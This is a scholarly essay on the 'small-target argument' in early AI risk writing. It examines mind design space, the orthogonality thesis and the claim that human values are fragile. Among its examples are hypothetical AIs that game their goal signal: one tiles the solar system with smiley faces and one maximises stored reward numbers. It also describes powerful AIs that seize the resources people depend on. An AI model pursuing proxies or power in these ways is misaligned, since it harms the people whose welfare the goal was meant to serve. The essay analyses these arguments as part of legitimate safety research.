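# Mind design space and the small-target argument in early AI risk writing

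## The argument and where it came from

The small-target argument is an early argument about the risks of artificial intelligence. Its conclusion is that a very capable AI will not act well towards people unless its makers know, in some detail, how to build one that does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers around the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit organisation in California, developed it between about 2001 and 2012, when nobody had a system to test it on. They pictured the set of all possible minds as a space, which they called mind design space. Each mind is one point in it, usually standing for the programs that could implement that mind. They held that minds with goals good for humans make up a tiny part of the space, and that a builder who does not know how to aim for that part will miss it.

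Pieced together from several texts, the argument runs like this:

1. Possible minds are very many, and they differ from one another far more than people do.
2. Only a few of them have goals whose pursuit would be good for humans.
3. A sufficiently capable mind gets what it aims at, so its goals settle what happens.
4. Therefore an AI made by people who do not know how to aim for those few minds will probably be bad for us.

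The conclusion includes the word "probably", but none of the premises justifies it. The premise that friendly minds are few describes only what the space contains. How likely an AI is to be friendly depends on how a person or procedure picks a mind from that space, and no premise covers that. Almost no strings of letters are English sentences, yet nearly every line in a newspaper is part of one, because the writers didn't choose letters at random.

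Whether the argument works depends on how one fills in this missing step. On the random-draw reading, the step is something close to a lottery, in which every possible mind has a near-equal chance of becoming the first powerful AI. This reading also needs a measure, a rule that gives each part of a space a size or weight, because without one "few" and "most" have no clear sense for a set with infinitely many members. On the search reading, designers and algorithms look for minds that work, and the question is what in their search would favour the friendly ones.

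People close to the institute knew that part of the argument was unsettled. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion of the plans of the institute, which had by then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One speaker asked how the AIs "worse than paperclipping" are distributed around the Friendly ones in mind design space. (An AI that turns everything into paperclips is the stock example of a worthless outcome.) The speaker also asked how much more steering it would take to get past those AIs, once a builder had steered well enough to get a general AI at all, and expected to find out only by trying to build the systems. Knowing what share of the whole space each kind of AI occupies would not answer that question, because it concerns builders who have already done most of the steering.

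### The setting

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and that each improvement would let them find the next.

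The institute wanted to build a safe AI of this kind as well as warn about the risks. It had launched its own project by 2001, so its writers were thinking as prospective builders with a specification to meet. They called the specification Friendly AI, with a capital F to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by behaviour, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition had to keep holding for AIs far above the human level, which ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs.

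Nobody had a working general AI, and the routes to one were hypothetical. Yudkowsky assumed by default a single "seed AI", a program that people design to improve itself. He thought this improvement would most likely be very fast, and advised planning for it to take weeks or hours. The other route under discussion was directed evolution, in which programmers breed and select populations of programs. He doubted the institute's project would ever need it, and thought a diverse society of evolving AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

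Neural networks also existed, as did gradient descent, the standard way of training them, which repeatedly changes a network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed neural networks among the field's common tools, alongside search trees and genetic algorithms. He thought they might help in the first stages of a general AI but could not replace a designed system of many specialised parts. Language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict human text and then, usually, to behave as assistants, were still a long way from being a route to general AI. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have read widely in the archives of the internet, but in 2001 he treated that reading as a source of facts about people rather than as a source of the AI's goals.

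### The habit the writers were arguing against

Much of this early writing was aimed at readers who expected an AI to think and want as people do. Yudkowsky (2008) explained this mistake at length in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, starting with genetics. If a useful trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only one organism in 1,024 has the working trait. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only where nearly every member of a species already has the parts, which is why people share most of their mental equipment and notice mainly the differences. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it well by putting themselves in its place. People still do this with things that don't share that evolutionary history.

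Yudkowsky's example is the pulp magazine cover on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. He supposed that the artist thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman and never considered what the alien's mind would find attractive. If challenged, the artist might answer that a sufficiently advanced alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Yudkowsky had already complained in 2001 about a similar argument he kept hearing about AI. People would grant that a program lacks some human instinct, then argue that it would install the instinct in itself because the instinct is useful.

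Yudkowsky cited an experiment that Barrett and Keil published in 1996 as evidence that the habit is real. Their subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group heard the stories told about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors over every square centimetre of the earth, and humanised it too, though less than the first group humanised God. This is decent evidence that people keep the habit even when it contradicts their stated beliefs, but it concerns how people imagine other minds and gives no information about what an AI would want.

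In the 2001 text, Yudkowsky imagined a young AI being punched in the nose. A human would punch back or make an effort not to, but the AI would note the punch and consider standing somewhere else next time. Retaliation in humans is a complex instinct that natural selection built because it helped them survive and reproduce, and Yudkowsky wrote that such instincts do not appear in source code by themselves. He treated selfishness the same way, arguing that a mind has self-centred goals only if something gave it them, as evolution did in humans.

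In 2001 this argument was mostly reassuring. Unless someone wrote resentment or lust for power into a program, it would have no motive for the rebellion familiar from films. When people asked whether AIs would come to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, Yudkowsky asked where those goals would come from. But the same reasoning leaves no grounds for expecting kindness by default, since human kindness is also a complex evolved trait.

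By the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky was applying the point to both hopeful and fearful predictions. He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for inferring that an AI will do something because it could: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. It is the same mistake to conclude that an AI will wipe us out or cure our diseases because it could, without considering whether it would have a motive to.

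Taken alone, the case against anthropomorphism supports only the claim that nobody can infer an AI's goals, good or bad, from its intelligence, not that those goals would probably be bad for us. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky advised readers to resist generalising over all possible minds, and described the task as choosing to create one particular process whose good effects a person could legitimately assert. That advice is hard to reconcile with the random-draw reading, which treats the whole argument as a generalisation over possible minds.

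### What each text added

The idea of a target comes from the 2001 text. Yudkowsky reasoned that as long as 95% of people agree they would rather an AI did not exterminate the species, programmers have at least one definite thing to aim for, and whether they can hit it is a separate question. He also supported the premise about power, arguing that the first AI to improve itself beyond the human level would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical control over the world. He used a thermostat to show what it means to have a goal. Countless arrangements of the molecules in a room count as "73 degrees", and the thermostat steers the room into one of them from wherever it starts. He was far more optimistic about the difficulty than he later became. He hoped to win with safety margins to spare, and he thought a properly built AI could find and correct its programmers' moral mistakes,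 provided it wanted to.

Yudkowsky added the contrast between evolution and design in 2002. He argued that humans are poor examples of minds in general because hunter-gatherer life shaped their emotions and their thinking has to run on slow neurons working in parallel. Evolution can only assemble a system from parts that are already useful, whereas a human designer can plan several new parts together and add them all at once, so an AI need not develop through the same steps as humans did. This widened the range of minds that could be built and meant that a designer with foresight would choose among them.

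The tone had changed by 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. He thought that keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest problem was finding a form of goal that does not wipe out humanity as a side effect. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, may end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He proposed that the something nice should be the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which is roughly what people would agree in wishing for if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He contrasted these problems with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", for which blind tinkering would be enough. He added that more computing power helps the tinkerers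 but does not help anyone build Friendly AI. This is nearly the conclusion of the small-target argument, and it rests on comparing people who tinker blindly with people who try to build Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky combined these ideas in his chapter on global risk, which circulated as a draft dated 31 August 2006 and was published by Oxford University Press in 2008. He wrote that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter contains his map of minds, with all of humanity as a tiny circle in one corner. He also introduced the term "optimization process" there for anything that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some measure, such as natural selection, a human designer or a training algorithm. The result of such a process can be predictable even when its steps are not, just as a passenger being driven to the airport through unfamiliar streets can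 predict the destination but not the turns. The term let him discuss what a system brings about without assuming that it had human motives.

He also used it to explain what he thought would go wrong. He observed that engineers design a particular bridge that they can say will hold a thirty-ton truck, rather than predicting whether an arbitrary structure will. He feared that AI researchers would instead combine algorithms that happened to work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and still believe the result would be friendly. He allowed that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as researchers recognize that they don't know.

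Blog posts from 2008 and 2009 brought the argument to more readers. Yudkowsky devoted a post to the map of minds, worked out a way to measure optimization power in bits, and argued that human values are fragile, meaning that losing even one could remove most of the future's value. Some of the posts were part of a long dispute with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, over how suddenly a self-improving AI would pull ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected that exchange in a book.

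## The space of possible minds and what its size proves

Yudkowsky gave his fullest description of mind design space in a blog post of 25 June 2008, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. People often asked him what AIs would be like and what they would do. He called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that studying a few of them tells you about the rest. He compared the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Humans do form a natural class, since they all share one brain architecture.

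### The map

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the space of possible minds as a sphere with nested regions. All humans fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand people. A wider volume holds "posthuman" minds, which are everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere holds all other possible minds, including AIs too odd to count as posthuman.

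The sphere of possible minds sits inside a larger space of optimization processes. Yudkowsky needed this larger space for natural selection, which designs complicated things without being a mind. He thought AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, might belong there too. He called it "awfully stupid" for something so powerful, because it could not recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, asked in the comments for a proof and said he would treat the remark as an opinion until he saw one.

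Other commenters questioned the concept of mind design space itself. One complained that Yudkowsky had never said what a mind is, noting that human brains count, evolution does not, and AIXI may or may not. Another asked why anyone should believe that a space of minds in general exists. Someone replied that it exists in the same sense as the set of all integers, as a natural and useful abstraction. That is a fair answer to the second complaint, but it doesn't settle what counts as a mind, and a claim about "most minds" depends on that definition.

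The regions are also defined by different criteria. Yudkowsky drew the transhuman ellipse around minds we would recognise as people, and the posthuman volume around whatever such people could turn into. In the map from his earlier chapter on global risk, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) quotes it in *The Universe of Minds*, the circle around humanity holds all biological life. Both drawings are good for showing which kinds of mind include which others. Neither has a scale, so the small size of the human dot illustrates Yudkowsky's view but can't be evidence for it.

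### People, petunias and AIs

The post opens with ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a freely rotating part. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has hardly changed in two billion years, because a mutation in a gene that many others depend on tends to break everything that relies on it. People and petunias therefore share it, and Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

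Phil Goetz agreed in the comments that the space of possible minds is very large, but called this argument invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life uses roughly the same set of Lego bricks to build very different things. He compared the argument to one he thought was obviously wrong, that because every English document contains the word "the", any two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu.

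One commenter did not see how this was relevant to the post. In evolution, working parts stay in place because other parts come to depend on them. On this reading, Yudkowsky claimed that AI design has no such history, so AIs need not share a common core. Another commenter asked why two works from different cultures couldn't differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu, and the reply was "They could be, but usually aren't."

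I think that short answer is the best point in the thread. Common descent guarantees that living things are at least somewhat alike, but biology gives programs no such guarantee. Two AI designs could therefore be extremely different, which is all that Yudkowsky's "might" requires. But this is no reason to expect great differences between the AIs that people actually build. Goetz was also right that one shared part shows little about overall similarity. A person is close to a petunia in molecular machinery, but much closer to a chatbot in conversation.

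### A trillion bits

Yudkowsky then put a number on the space. He considered only minds whose makeup a person could specify in a trillion bits or less, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each bit has two settings, so a trillion of them can take 2 to the trillionth power different forms, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. (Including all the shorter descriptions only about doubles it.)

He concluded from this that a claim of the form "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it. A claim of the form "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true, since it needs only one example. His main moral was that people should resist generalising over the whole space, whether to say that all minds do something or that none do.

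The figure is only an upper bound on the number of possible minds, because many of the possible strings would not run as programs, many that ran would not be minds, and different programs can behave identically. This hardly matters, since the number would still be enormous after any reasonable reduction.

The step from "chances" to a conclusion is more doubtful. Suppose that each of N minds had the same probability p of being an exception to some rule, independently of the others. The probability that the rule has no exceptions is then (1 − p)^N. For an N of this size, that is practically zero unless p is extremely small, which is why the count is so persuasive. But the calculation holds only if p is greater than zero and the minds are independent. Both assumptions fail if the rule follows from something that all programs share.

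Some months later, a commenter on the post gave the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. The rule "no mind of a trillion bits can do this" has two to the trillionth power chances to fail but never does, so the claim that some such mind can do it is false despite having just as many chances to be true. The same goes for any other limit on computation, since every program, however many there are, computes only computable functions.

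The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's reasoning works when property X corresponds to a particular bit in the description. If X means "the seventeenth bit is a one", half of all trillion-bit strings have it. Nobody knows of any such link for curiosity or kindness. The commenter also conceded that the halting result is true of rocks as well as minds, and so proposed a rule specific to minds, that an input always changes a mind's internal state. This example is weaker because the rule could just as well be part of the definition of "mind".

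Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had qualified his statements. He had indeed written only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property" one might imagine. With that qualification the existence claim is reasonable, but its support comes from logical consistency rather than the size of the space. It is believable that a mind could love nothing but paperclips because one can describe such a mind without contradiction, and this would be just as convincing if the space were a billion times smaller.

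The advice against generalising about all possible minds, which Yudkowsky also gave in his chapter on global risk, still holds. Anyone who claims that every intelligent machine must turn out kind, or that every one must turn out hostile, has to identify a law that would make this true.

### From "possible" to "probable"

The claim that minds of a given type exist is compatible with their making up almost any share of the space. Suppose each mind is a string of a trillion bits, and a mind is kind whenever a particular thousand of those bits are set in one particular way. There would then be 2 to the power of (a trillion minus a thousand) kind minds, a number with about 301 billion digits, but only one mind in 2 to the thousandth power would be kind.

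Even the share is not a probability, because the probability also depends on how a mind gets picked. This issue came up when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened the post for discussion. A commenter called Shmi responded to the worry that someone might one day create simulated people and torture them. Shmi argued that torture as humans understand it is a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and asked why it should be singled out from all the other possibilities.

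Another commenter, wedrifid, replied that the odds are "almost entirely unrelated to the proportion of mind-space" that such machines make up, because nobody would pick one at random. If one ever existed, somebody would have either chosen it deliberately or made a comparatively tiny error while aiming for a Friendly AI.

The reply also applies to the missing step in the small-target argument, since Shmi likewise infers a low probability from a tiny share of the space. Wedrifid feared near misses for a different reason, which concerns what happens when people aim at a Friendly AI and get something slightly wrong. The size of the space doesn't determine whether that fear is justified. In the same thread, a commenter called stcredzero noted that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a limited set of AIs, however boundless the possible ones are.

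### Two other maps

The idea of a space of possible minds predates Yudkowsky. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, credits Aaron Sloman with first describing the challenge it poses, in the 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Shanahan used the idea to look beyond the benevolent and psychopathic AIs of popular fiction and explore a region where an AI has no built-in commitment to a deep division between itself and the world. He presented such a mind as conceivable but did not estimate how common such minds are.

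Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, cared much more about the structure of the space than its size. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain those abilities by studying different virtual machines, meaning systems described by how they process information rather than by their hardware. He listed many ways these systems could differ, including whether they work in series or in parallel and whether they can model other minds, postpone goals, or have motives about their own motives.

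He predicted that these differences would form "a very richly structured space" with "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022), rather than a scale from mindless to brilliant. He wanted to compare systems in detail instead of sorting them into those that have the essence of mind and those that lack it. Thermostats and engine speed controllers could be among the simple cases.

In later work Sloman added a second space to the space of possible designs. It contains possible "niches", which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet, and he proposed studying how the two spaces map onto each other. Many architectures can succeed in different ways, so he saw no reason to look for a single right one. Judging a design means asking how well it meets the requirements of a given niche, and the answer usually involves trade-offs. He thought both spaces contained sharp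 breaks, where a small change in design or requirements makes a large difference.

Yudkowsky's map leaves out this second space. A huge region of design space may stay empty because nothing in it meets a requirement that anyone has, while a small region fills up because its designs are useful. Sloman's scheme doesn't predict which requirements will shape powerful AI, or whether they will favour kindness, but it shows that a forecast has to start from them.

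Yampolskiy instead made the space as abstract as possible. He assumed materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, and inferred that accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. He therefore treated all minds as programs that show intelligence if given a suitable body, real or virtual. Every program is a string of ones and zeros, which represents a whole number, so the minds are a subset of the whole numbers.

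To prove that the subset is infinite, he took a mind M with a favourite number N. Copying M and changing the favourite number to N + 1 gives a new mind, since he assumed that a difference of a single fact is enough to make two minds distinct, and this step can be repeated forever. In his second proof, each new mind pauses a nanosecond longer than the last after every step of computation. Because the minds are a subset of the whole numbers, they are also countable, which means they could in principle all be put in a numbered list.

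The derivation works given his assumptions, but it shows less variety than "infinitely many" suggests. All the minds in the first proof are alike except for a favourite number. If changing that number doesn't affect whether M is kind or cruel, the proof yields infinitely many kind minds from a kind M and infinitely many cruel minds from a cruel one. Both sets are countably infinite, so we can't find out which is larger by counting their members; we would need a measure, which the proof doesn't supply.

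Yampolskiy also described a procedure that would generate every mind by going through the whole numbers in order, checking whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. The checking is a problem because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program does. Yampolskiy suggested an arbitrary time limit, which would ensure that the check finishes but allow mistakes. The theorem presumably rules out a general test for friendliness too. People can still prove things about a particular program they designed with the proof in mind, which is the kind of work Yudkowsky had recommended.

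At the end of the paper, Yampolskiy proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study the space of possible minds. Its tasks would include finding out how minds are distributed over the space, and how evolution, drives and design choices make some regions denser than others. He also predicted that the field would highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge. The prediction may well be correct, but he made it before the work on distribution needed to support it had been done.

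A more recent version of the map, in AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *The space of minds*, relies less on size. Karpathy describes a large space in which animal intelligence is a single point or a little cloud. He attributes the cloud's position to the pressures that formed animals, such as a dangerous physical world, natural selection and life in groups. He expects AI to be different because it comes from a very different kind of optimization.

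### The orthogonality thesis

All these maps cover minds of every level of ability, but the small-target argument is about very capable ones. Someone could accept that stupid or mediocre minds have all sorts of goals and still hold that intelligence brings better ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post held roughly this view and was annoyed that Yudkowsky seemed to ignore it. The commenter thought that minds tend to converge on traits such as curiosity, altruism and egalitarianism as they become more general.

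The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the question directly. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, began with a map much like Yudkowsky's, on which humans form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he wrote, but only because we are used to judging by human differences. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side. (He added in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions, a concession Goetz would have liked.)

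Bostrom then stated the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. Almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final ...". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any end, whether curing diseases or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

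He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The main philosophical objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and be motivated to do it. Bostrom noted that this objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. But he didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he argued that even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

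Bostrom also borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is what Bostrom meant by intelligence. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, partly because it excludes the kinds of wisdom that people might expect to come with good goals.

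The result is a strong reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees kindness. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible "in principle", so it is compatible with the commenter's convergence if that means only that most intelligent minds that come to exist will be altruistic. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is sorted because of how the factory made it.

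Bostrom wrote in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He suggested three ways to predict what such an agent would want. One could look at what its designers intended, if they were competent enough to build it in, or at whether it had inherited motives from a human brain copied into software. Both methods require knowing where the agent came from. The third is to work out which intermediate aims would be useful for a wide range of final goals.

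He did claim that some goals are more likely than others, or at least easier to produce. He wrote that it might be possible, with deliberate effort, to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build one that places final value only on calculating the decimals of pi. Earlier in the paper he had said, without the "probably", that it would be easier to build one whose goal was counting sand or making paperclips.

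The small-target argument needs this claim, and the orthogonality thesis does not imply it. The claim is about how hard different goals are to build, and Bostrom supports it in the paper with little more than the observation that such goals are simple. Even if he is right, people don't usually build whatever is easiest. Hardly anyone would want a superintelligence that cares only about pi, so one would most likely come about through a mistake or neglect. Whether mistakes tend to produce simple goals depends on how people build the system.

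## Why friendly goals were thought to be a small target

Bostrom thought it was easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one that values human welfare. A programmer can state the goal of counting sand in a line, but nobody has managed to do that for human welfare. Yudkowsky tried to explain the difference in blog posts from 2007 and 2009, arguing that human values have many parts, that no short rule generates them, and that leaving out a single part can ruin the result.

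The small-target argument requires both that friendly goals are complex, and so take a long description, and that nearly all the alternatives close to them are failures. Complexity alone doesn't make a target small. An exact description of a forest, tree by tree, would be enormously long, but a forest with a few trees missing is still a forest, and countless other arrangements of trees would also be forests.

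### The burning house

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined that your elderly mother is inside a burning building and that you, in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specified occurs. It has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so you scan a photograph of your mother and set the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

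The pump also has a Regret Button, and it is set to make any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls and kills you before you can reach it. This future meets the condition just as well as one in which you are satisfied, because you don't press the button in either.

If you add a rule against exploding the building, your mother might instead fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule excludes a failure that somebody has thought of, but people overlook most failures because they would never consider such plans themselves. Yudkowsky gave a real example from biology, in which some early biologists expected selection for small populations to lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When researchers imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

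He then asked what would make a rescue a good one. You want your mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatised. You would reluctantly let the family dog die to save her, but you wouldn't trade another person's life for hers. What if that person were a convicted murderer? What if saving her meant destroying every surviving copy of a Bach fugue? Most people have some response to such questions, and it can't be derived from distance from a building.

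Yudkowsky granted that all these judgments have a finite description, since a brain is finite. The technical name for the length of the shortest such description is Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it was large, and concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." (In a note added in May 2024, during a dispute about the post, he said that it concerns the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not of what it could understand.)

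Yudkowsky's post *Thou Art Godshatter* gives an evolutionary reason to expect this complexity. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but an ancestor who pursued that single goal directly would have done badly because they knew too little about how to achieve it. The concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and biologists worked out the full range of causes of reproductive success only within the last hundred years. Instead of that one goal, evolution gave people many separate wants, such as hunger and affection, that had tended to help spread genes.

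The burning house example is convincing evidence that distance is a terrible stand-in for what you want, and that a list of prohibitions will probably have gaps. It is weaker evidence about how long a full description of human values would be. Utilitarians have long held that one principle, such as maximising happiness, covers all these cases. Yudkowsky rejected that view in one sentence of the 2007 post.

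A short instruction can also point to something complicated without generating it. Yudkowsky thought you could safely tell a genie to do what you should wish for, provided the genie shared your values. His proposal for coherent extrapolated volition also relies on pointing. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. An AI that studied Fred could work out that he would want box B. Its programmers wouldn't have to write out Fred's values, because his brain already contains them, but they would need a procedure for getting from his brain to his wishes. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to write that procedure with ordinary programming, and that the programmers would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. So programmers might need to supply much less than a full description of human values, although the part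 that remains may be very hard to get right.

### Losing one part

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He said those goals must also inherit "metamorals", the standards people use when they revise their morals.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. He imagined a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, which would find the best experience it could and replay it forever. Another mind might want all the right feelings but not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend when there was no friend. He also described a mind that makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether this last case was possible.

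Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not come to value novelty as humans do just because it needed to be effective. He anticipated the objection that any successful mind would have to get bored, since an agent that keeps repeating the same action misses better options. An agent that wants as much as possible of some quantity does need to explore, but only until further searching is no longer worthwhile. After that, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. Humans, however, want some novelty for its own sake.

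Yudkowsky claimed that more than one of the possible omissions is fatal, not that all of them are. He also wrote that the full defence of his claim relied on about three quarters of his posts on the blog, which he did not try to summarise there. His examples therefore illustrate how an omission could be fatal but don't establish how many would be.

The minds in these examples have nearly all of human morality, but two AIs in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay have almost none of it. One learns to make people smile and ends up making tiny smiley faces. The other has a "reward button" that its users press when it pleases them, and it goes on to fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. In both cases the builders chose a signal that normally accompanies human satisfaction, and the AI found a way to produce the signal without the satisfaction.

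People make similar substitutions without any AI. The philosopher Sven Neth lists several at the start of *Against Proxy Optimization*, including test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Each is related to the thing people care about but leaves some of it out. An incomplete goal is not automatically disastrous, and Neth goes on to discuss when maximising such a proxy does harm.

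### Forty features

The size of the target depends heavily on how much error is tolerable. Suppose, for illustration, that friendliness depends on 40 features of an AI's goals, each of which is either right or wrong. If every feature must be right, only one of the roughly 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible combinations is friendly.

Now suppose that any 35 correct features are enough. Adding up the combinations with no errors, one error and so on up to five gives

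1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 + 658,008 = 760,099.

The share that qualifies rises from one in 1.1 trillion to about one in 1.4 million. This makes the target nearly 20 bits larger, where each bit is a doubling.

Yudkowsky claims that only some omissions are fatal. For example, if 10 of the 40 features are indispensable and at least 25 of the other 30 are also needed, 174,437 combinations qualify, which makes the target about 17 bits larger than if all 40 had to be right. The target can therefore be fairly tolerant overall even if a few omissions are fatal.

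These shares are probabilities only if each feature has an even chance of being right, regardless of the others. There are good reasons to doubt that independence. An AI that learned its goals from people might pick up a dislike of repetition and a concern for real friends from the same source. In the extreme case, one even-chance event settles all 40 features, so the probability of a perfect result is one half even though there are still 1.1 trillion combinations. Dependence can also hurt the builders, since a single mistake about whose wishes count could spoil most of the features at once.

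### What counts as a hit

The size of the target in this example also depends on the outcome sought. Suppose that the best possible future requires all 40 features, that any 35 are enough for an acceptable one, and that human survival requires only five particular features, with the rest free to vary. The target is then tiny for the best future, less tiny for an acceptable one, and fairly large for survival, which is possible under about 34 billion combinations, or one in 32.

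Early writers moved between these standards. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", although an AI could be safe without being benevolent. In 2004 he more carefully distinguished the problem of finding something nice for an AI to do from the problem of keeping it from wiping out humanity. By 2009 he was judging futures by their worth, so a future in which people survived but endlessly repeated one experience would count as a failure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) combined the standards when they warned that an AI with different goals could be "disastrous for humans and what we value".

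In 2009, Yudkowsky counted a wide range of futures as good, including a galactic civilisation of strange beings who pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with. But he thought only a narrow set of goals would lead to any such civilisation instead of a universe full of paperclips.

A game developer proposed a much lower standard in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* (2012; "FAI" is short for Friendly AI). The developer wrote that a superhuman AI that diverted a very small part of its effort to charity would be the best thing that ever happened to us. The evolutionary process that made humans had no trace of friendliness in it, yet people make some sacrifices to protect endangered species. If an AI kept nearly all the universe for its own projects and left people one flourishing planet, almost all the value of the best future would be lost, but most people alive today would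 call the outcome a success.

The AI would still need the right sort of reason to leave us the planet. The same developer imagined an AI that truly loves humanity, decides that people need putting out of their misery like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that makes them blissfully happy until they die. Some readers of Yudkowsky's map of minds worried about this kind of "near miss". Counting hits and misses cannot represent a near miss, because it treats every miss as equally bad.

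Even if only a few goals lead to the best future, that alone gives little reason to expect extinction. A writer who predicts extinction also has to show that goals which miss the best future tend to miss easier targets, such as human survival. The usual reason given is that a powerful AI with almost any ambitious goal would seek the resources people depend on. This claim about AI behavior doesn't follow from the complexity or fragility of human values.

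### Faces with noses

Katja Grace (2022) made the best-known objection to the fragility claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She accepted that human values are complex, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples each set one component of value to zero. We can learn little from them about what happens when every component is slightly off, which is the kind of error she expected from an AI that learns from a lot of data.

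Grace argued that faces could be called fragile in the same way as values, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. But systems trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. On a website of machine-generated portraits, she found almost none that were obviously misshapen, though she had once seen a face of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She guessed that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after the methods changed.

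Grace also denied that human values are a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. Incentives widen the acceptable range further, because most people with bad values behave tolerably when it benefits them, though she thought this would help less with very capable AIs. She concluded that showing an AI's values will be imperfect is not enough, because nobody knows how close they have to be.

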